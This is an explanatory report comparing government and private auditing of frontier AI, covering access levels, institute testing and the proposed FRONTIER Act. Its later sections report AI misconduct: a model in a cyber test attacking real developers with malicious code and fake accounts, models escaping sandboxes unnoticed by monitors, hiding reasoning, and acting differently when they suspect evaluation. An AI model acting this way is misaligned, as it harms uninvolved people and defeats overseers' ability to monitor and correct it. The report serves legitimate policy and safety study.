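# Who should audit advanced AI: government auditors, private auditors and mixed arrangements

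## What an AI audit is and who can carry it out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that developed it, against stated claims or standards, carried out by someone outside the developer's own team. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the most capable level available at the time. These companies test their own models before release, but they choose which findings to publish, and they earn money by releasing the models. An outsider has less reason to pass a model just to meet a launch date, and may think of tests the developer's staff missed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes both points, and warns that tests which reliably measure what the tester intends remain very hard to build.

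A government can employ outside auditors itself, require developers to hire them, or do some of each. The choice affects how much auditors can learn about a developer and what happens when their findings are bad.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Writers on the subject often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that favours private auditors under public supervision, defines each separately. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. A verification establishes whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims, then assures others that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

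Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot help an amateur break into a computer network, that training used a certain amount of computing power, and that a safety committee approved the release. Giving the model hacking tasks and counting its successes is an evaluation, while checking the computing figure against the data centre's logs is a verification. An auditor might do both, then read the committee's minutes, ask staff whether the committee could really have refused approval, and sign a conclusion that a customer or regulator can rely on.

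By this standard, much of what people call AI auditing is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples at the lowest of their proposed assurance levels.

Two public bodies and two private ones come up constantly in this debate. One of the public bodies is CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. NIST, its parent institute, describes its task on the official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).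 Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece written the next day, read this as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The present name matches a September 2026 executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In older sources, CAISI refers to the same body.

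The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is CAISI's British government counterpart. Its budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. METR is a private non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and has reviewed developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research, a smaller private organisation, mainly tests whether models deceive the people using or overseeing them.

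The word "audit" can obscure the different kinds of work these bodies do. Buck Shlegeris, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. He counts METR's and UK AISI's dangerous-capability tests, Apollo's tests for scheming and CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as fact generation. He counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models as evidence analysis, because METR was judging a case that the developer had already assembled. Shlegeris finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, group the two together, since the skills seem so different and he sees no clear reason for one organisation to have both. If he is right, a government laboratory that excels at testing models' hacking abilities may still be poorly placed to judge a company's safety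 argument. He also suspects that outsiders will generate only a small share of the facts that matter, which would leave any auditor, public or private, relying heavily on what the company reports.

### What an audit can examine

An audit can look at the model, at the system and its security, or at the company's governance.

The model is the trained network itself, and auditors usually examine what it can do and how it tends to behave. The system is what people use, which includes the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, its standing instructions, the tools it can operate and the checks on who may log in. The system's security includes protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Governance covers who decides on a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff can raise a concern and get an answer. Brundage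 and colleagues instead group models with systems and add computing hardware as a separate subject, partly because records of a company's chip use could reveal a large training run that it never announced.

A sound finding about one of these can mislead about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly report that a company's public chatbot refuses dangerous requests while the company runs a less restricted version internally. Or the filters on the public service might work perfectly while the model's weights are stored on a poorly defended server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the filters. Outside assessors have nonetheless concentrated on models. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

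### How much the auditor sees

The terms for describing an auditor's access come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI audits, and later work mostly follows its usage.

With **black-box access**, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The auditor can still discover, for example, that the model will write working code to exploit a known software flaw, by asking for the code and running it. The developer can make this access more useful by supplying a version without the usual refusals, so that the auditor can tell whether a model is unable to do something or merely declines. But there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and Casper and colleagues describe black-box methods as unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such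 as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

**Grey-box access** adds some of the model's internals, commonly the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose an auditor asks ten times for a step in a hazardous procedure and gets ten wrong answers. The probabilities might show that the model gives the right answer about one time in fifty. A persistent user would eventually get that answer, even though ten attempts would usually miss it.

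**White-box access** lets an auditor examine everything, including the weights and the model's internal activity as it produces an answer, and so look for things the model's outputs do not reveal. For instance, researchers have found internal patterns that they associate with lying and honesty, so an auditor could check whether the lying pattern is present when a model denies having a capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, judge that this level allows the most accurate evaluations and carries the greatest security risk.

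Sources disagree about where one level of access ends and the next begins. Charnock and colleagues classify some fine-tuning (further training of the model by the auditor) as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues list it under white-box. Charnock and colleagues also count seeing the model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* gives it as an example of grey-box. An audit report that lists what the auditor could do is therefore more informative than one that says only "grey-box access".

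Even full access to a model leaves out most of what an auditor of governance would need. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" to mean access to these other materials, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's internal tests. Without them, an auditor with all the model's weights could not assess how the developer chose its training data or whether it ran the tests it described.

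Developers have a reason to limit auditors' access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that, leaving resources aside, the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Developers can offer stronger access with less risk by letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developers' servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Someone must still decide which auditors to trust with that access.

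### Who can do the auditing

Public employees can carry out the audit. CAISI and UK AISI already evaluate models, though their work falls short of a full audit of a company. A government can also hire a private auditor and receive the report. A developer can hire a private auditor under an ordinary contract, or hire one licensed by the state. Some proposals call these licensed auditors independent verification organisations. Public and private auditors can also divide the work. For example, government staff could test for weapons-related capabilities while a private firm examines the company's governance.

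People describe several of these arrangements as "contracted out", but they differ greatly depending on who hires the auditor. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an essay from the private audit firm BABL AI, calls whoever commissions an audit the "engaging party" and notes that this may be a regulator or the company being audited. The same auditor could run the same tests for either client. When the client is a government agency, the agency sets the questions and gets the answers, and the auditor depends on it for further work. This can create its own bias, since the agency may prefer certain conclusions, but the developer does not control the auditor's pay.

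When a developer hires an assessor, the company being examined is also the customer. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and that assessors who need access to the next model may feel pressure to soften a finding about the current one. Developers also sometimes hire assessors to help with testing rather than to check the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists providing extra expertise or capacity during intensive testing as one use of outside assessors, and says that such work is less about evaluating safety claims. This help may be sensible to buy, but it gives the public much less than an audit would.

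The arrangements differ in who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor sees, and who can act on the findings. The table shows what is usual, though particular laws and contracts can change this.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What does the auditor see? | Who acts on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public employees audit | Government | Government, from taxes or fees | What the law compels or the developer agrees to show | A public authority, if it has the power; otherwise the developer |
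| Government hires a private auditor | Government | Government, from taxes or fees | What the government can secure for its contractor | The government client, within its legal powers |
| Developer hires an auditor without a state licence | Developer | Usually the developer, sometimes a charity | What the contract allows | Developer |
| Developer hires a state-licensed auditor | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer | What the licensing rules require, plus anything the contract adds | Developer; the state, if the licensing law gives it a role |
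| Public and private auditors divide the work | Government for its share; government or developer for the rest | Public money, developers' money or both | Different material for each auditor | Depends on which auditor reports to whom |

Developers could pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry-wide levy and a fund controlled by a regulator, either of which would allow this. They also suggest payment by insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. They recommend research before anyone settles on an arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

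Government auditors do not automatically get better access, either. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private one, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

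An auditor that can find problems may not have the power to act on them. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release testing by UK AISI and CAISI has found safety problems that developers then fixed. However, CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements, which do not give it the authority to hold back a release if the developer disagrees with its findings.

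## How government institutes test AI models

CAISI and UK AISI test unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them. The developer supplies a model, government staff choose and run the tests and share the results with the developer, and some of the results are published. Neither institute can legally demand a model, so the developer's consent matters most for getting access. It also limits what staff can test and largely determines what happens to their findings.

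### The agreement

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements cover research and testing before and after a model's public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In August 2026 the White House finished a separate framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release. Developers may decline these tests too, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

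UK AISI has no more power than its American counterpart. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this. AISI does not appear to want to be a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help write technical standards and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

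Government institutes may need more than a willing developer to test a model before release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partner countries received the models, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The interruption was short,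 but the models went on sale during it, and the arrangement was meant to allow testing before release.

### What the developer supplies

Government institutes often test a less restricted model than the one ordinary customers get, which has filters and is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST, and UK AISI runs some of its tests with safety filters off. No law requires developers to prepare these less restricted versions.

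CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This is one of the few advantages that a private auditor would struggle to match, because checking whether a model's advice on weapons is correct may require secret information. NIST tells CAISI to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Specialists from other agencies may join its tests, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

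The developer also decides which version of the model to hand over, and when. Testers usually work on a snapshot, a copy saved at some point before release, and training may continue after that. In spring 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer snapshot. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this snapshot completed a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An institute that had tested only the first snapshot would have correctly reported that Mythos could not complete the exercise, but that report would have been misleading within weeks.

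### Choosing and running the tests

Government staff choose which risks to test for. NIST directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign systems. UK AISI also studies cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, along with how well safeguards hold up, whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, and whether another AI system could catch models that do not. The institutes do not need permission to investigate a question, but they cannot answer some questions without material that only the developer holds.

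In a basic hacking test, known as a capture-the-flag challenge, staff hide a protected piece of data in a simulated network and tell the model to retrieve it. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, read the results and try again. Larger exercises, called cyber ranges, require an attack with many stages. Staff repeat each exercise because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also convert the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. A task's length is the time it would take a person.

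UK AISI's staff test safeguards by acting as attackers and recording how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets around a model's safety rules in general. Tests of a model's tendencies rely more on staged scenarios. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. The scenario has to be convincing because the result is supposed to predict what the model would do in a real company.

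UK AISI publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. An outsider with the same software and test could in principle repeat a government result if the developer gave them the same model.

### What happens to the findings

The institute reports its findings to the developer, who decides what to fix. NIST says CAISI's agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements". UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, citing its parent department's annual report.

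Neither institute can block a release, but other parts of a government may be able to. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. But its evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes the outcome to a contest among the president's advisers. UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but Transformer judges it to have more influence within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

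A government institute does not always need the developer's cooperation to publish its results. CAISSI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cover Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, so CAISSI could test them without an agreement and had no unreleased product to keep confidential. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and much of that work is still not public. A government can also prevent its own testers from publishing, as happened in mid-2026, when CAISSI's public reports stopped.

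### Money and staff

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, part of the US Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Roughly $80–90 million a year, inferred from comparisons with CAISSI |
| Staff, July 2026 | Under a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's |
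| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Recent public findings | Mainly on Chinese open-weight models | Mainly on leading US models, some before release |

Reports of the funding gap between CAISSI and UK AISI differ because they use different American figures. ABC News puts CAISSI's yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISSI in 2026, because it adds half of the two-year loan, and puts UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" that, or just under $90 million. The two reports therefore nearly agree on the British budget. The eightfold gap is the better guide to regular budgets, since the loan will run out, while the sixfold gap is closer to what each institute could spend in 2026.

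Transformer gives the staffing gap as a ratio, without headcounts. The ratio may have grown since July, as ABC News mentioned departures from CAISI in November. The figures also imply that UK AISI has up to about twice as much money per employee, which matters because testing requires running expensive models many times. CAISI's staff is small, but Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

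### What the institutes have found

CAISI's public results mostly measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

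By summer, the gap between Chinese and American models looked smaller. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished testing it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Results on its safeguards and security were mixed. The assessment helps a government judge how large its lead is, but provides little evidence about whether the next American model is safe to release.

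UK AISI has published more about the American models. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its own trends report. Its testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried, though in one comparison the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but may not deter a determined group.

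UK AISI has struggled to keep its forecasts of models' cyber capabilities current. In November 2025 it estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. The newer Mythos snapshot also completed the institute's other cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts. Once a model can finish both of an institute's hardest exercises, staff have to build new ones to measure how much further its abilities go.

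Souly and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. AISI later worked with Anthropic to run improved versions of the tests on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

In December 2026 the institute reported that monitoring is getting harder. Developers often have one AI system watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the research by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. In such cases, a monitor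 that reads written reasoning would have no reasoning to check.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor could see only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs. If all the remaining runs counted as attempts, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The 45% figure measures how often the model escapes unnoticed once it tries, not how likely it is to escape in ordinary use.

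In July 2026 Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, which is puzzling given this record. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI is better at the work.

Unpublished work could explain some of the difference. CAISSI tests unreleased models and, as Brundage and colleagues noted, has found problems that developers then fixed. Its classified findings could not appear in a company's public document. But the halt to CAISSI's own reports would not by itself have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from mentioning an unclassified flaw, as they did for UK AISI. An institute with a sixth of the money would probably find fewer flaws anyway. The missing entries are decent evidence that CAISSI contributed less to these releases, but much weaker evidence that it is less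 skilled. A count of the flaws CAISSI has privately reported would help settle the matter, but its figure of more than 40 counts evaluations, some of which may have found nothing.

### When a government test went wrong

Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to solve a hacking challenge but acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's October account (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case as an attempted supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software the target relies on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute says it caused no real-world harm.

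UK AISI had made the cybertesting incident possible by giving the models access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters. It did this to learn what an attacker with the same tools could do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

Published figures for the incident differ because some count runs and others count individual actions. AISI's *Incident Report* lists unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs across several models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 separate actions within those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic counts only Mythos 5's runs and reports such actions in 9 of 43. Mythos 5 therefore went beyond the test in about one run in five, so the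 behaviour was probably not a fluke.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the runs began, and contained the incident within roughly an hour. The institute later promised real-time monitoring, tighter control of internet access and a review of how it designs tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A country that relied on one public auditor would have had a two-month gap in some of its most important tests.

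In a separate hacking test, which UK AISI staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but, according to AISI, did no damage and leaked nothing.

UK AISI describes its July incident as one of several across the sector, and a private firm running the same test with the same permissions would have faced the same risk, so none of this shows that a private auditor would have been safer. The incident does weaken any assumption that public employees test models safely by default. It also raises the question of who checks the auditor, because UK AISI investigated itself. Anthropic published a parallel assessment on the same day, but both organisations had reasons to care how the episode looked.

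### When the model suspects a test

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and read the model's reasoning to find out why it had attacked. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. It remains uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised in July that its targets were real, according to a passage from the original technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

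Later models seem even more alert to the possibility of a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

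A model might consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without behaving differently. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it counts only the cases where awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity and found this in 43% of their audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way those choices went or how large the effect was, both of which an auditor needs to know.

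Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it has no suspicion of a test, and never when it has one. If it is suspicious 96% of the time, about 40 of 1,000 test runs will be unsuspecting, and it will misbehave in about two of them, so the auditor measures a rate of 0.2%. In ordinary use, where the model has less reason for suspicion, the rate could be up to 25 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.2% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in ordinary use.

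Models can also make the opposite error, as in the July incident, when the model wrongly reasoned that it was in a simulation and the people were real. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things that it would otherwise avoid, and a developer could then argue that a bad result does not count. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept this argument too readily, and to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

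This problem affects both public and private auditors. Auditors can build more realistic tests, but models are getting better at noticing small signs that a test is artificial. Reading a model's reasoning helps as long as the reasoning is honest and complete. UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at keeping certain content out of their reasoning when told to, and OpenAI found that agents write much less reasoning once they know a monitor is watching. Anthropic's 43% figure came from the model's internals, so an outside auditor would need close to white-box access to check it.

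Evidence from real use avoids some of these difficulties. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, treats audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. An auditor who could read a developer's monitoring logs and incident records would learn how a model behaves in ordinary use. Under the current voluntary agreements, the developer decides whether to share those logs and records.

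## How private auditors work when developers pay them

Developers usually hire outside auditors by choice today. No US federal law requires it, so a developer can pick the auditor, decide how long the work lasts and hire a different one next time. Several American proposals would require the largest companies to hire an auditor and let the government decide who may do the work, though the developer would still pay.

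### Regulatory markets

Most of these proposals draw on regulatory markets, an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in April 2023. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private bodies to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these bodies but can choose which. The bodies compete to find cheaper or better methods, while the government checks their results and takes licences away from those that fall short.

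Suppose a government wants to stop public models from giving novices real help in making a nerve agent. Under ordinary regulation, officials would write down the tests a model must pass. In a regulatory market, they would set only the goal. One licensed body might have chemists question each model, while another might require developers to leave certain papers out of the training data. Officials would then spot-check models that each body had approved.

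Under this scheme, the government does not have to keep its own tests up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of the scheme, summarises its supporters' argument that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that fixed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the scheme, adds that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate, because much could depend on how customers adapt it.

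Competition improves auditing only if the government can tell good work from bad. Officials could compare auditors on a common harm by counting how often their clients cause it, but they could learn very little from track records when catastrophes are rare. If a careless auditor's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful auditor's clients had a 0.5% chance, the careless auditor would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after five years, against about 98% for the careful one. Officials would have to judge the auditors' methods instead, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

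### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal version of the idea is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license independent verification organisations (IVOs). It would require two kinds of audit, and the largest developers would need both.

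| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards good enough? |
| Auditor | A competent third party, with no licence needed | A licensed IVO |
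| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates. In the safety framework, which each large developer must publish, the developer explains how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. King compares the compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to check that it answers the question, and the IVO's assessment to judging the essay's argument. The compliance auditor has some serious work to do, such as assessing whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power, but a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would still pass.

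The IVO has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its harms, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the same model. A very useful model could also pass despite a substantial risk.

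Both kinds of auditor would have a right to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work, far more than CAISI or UK AISI can demand. A developer could require its compliance auditor to work on the premises and forbid it to take notes. It could restrict an IVO only in ways narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on what it saw. The IVO's work would also cover models that the company uses internally but has not released.

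The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavorable one, although it can still argue over a draft. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

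However, the bill itself does not require a developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. But if it gives access and responds on time, it can comply by saying that it disagrees, unless the Under Secretary's regulations add a duty to correct the problem.

The IVO system could also start late, because very large developers do not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. The bill authorises no money for the Under Secretary's office, and the fees it creates may cover only the cost of registering developers. The bill's longer predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, according to King.

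### Independence and licences

Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the developer nor its compliance auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

The bill leaves most of the equivalent rules for IVOs to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", but the authority includes deciding what counts as a conflict of interest. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and check its staff and leaders for conflicts. But its main customers would be AI companies. The bill sets no minimum term for an IVO's engagement and does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a bad report.

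The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO submitted a materially misleading plan or departs from its plan badly enough to impair its work. The same applies if the IVO is no longer independent of the industry, fails to meet its legal duties or relies on methods that new technology has made obsolete.

An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives the IVO a selfish reason to report bad news in writing. The threat of revocation depends on someone discovering the inadequate safeguards, which could take years if no disaster happens. Revocation is also hard to carry out when there are only two or three IVOs, because the clients of the one losing its licence would need another verifier.

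The bill gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their own wilful misconduct. A plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without such protection, nobody might enter the business, since a single claim could bankrupt a small auditor. But it also leaves licensing as nearly the only way to keep IVOs honest.

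### When an auditor finds a danger

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but cannot stop a release itself. The Secretary may issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use, but is not required to act.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can lead to up to ten years in prison.

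The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, depending on the department's legal grounds. The Secretary would have had to give written reasons and, for a final order, defend them in court.

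### Which models the bill would miss

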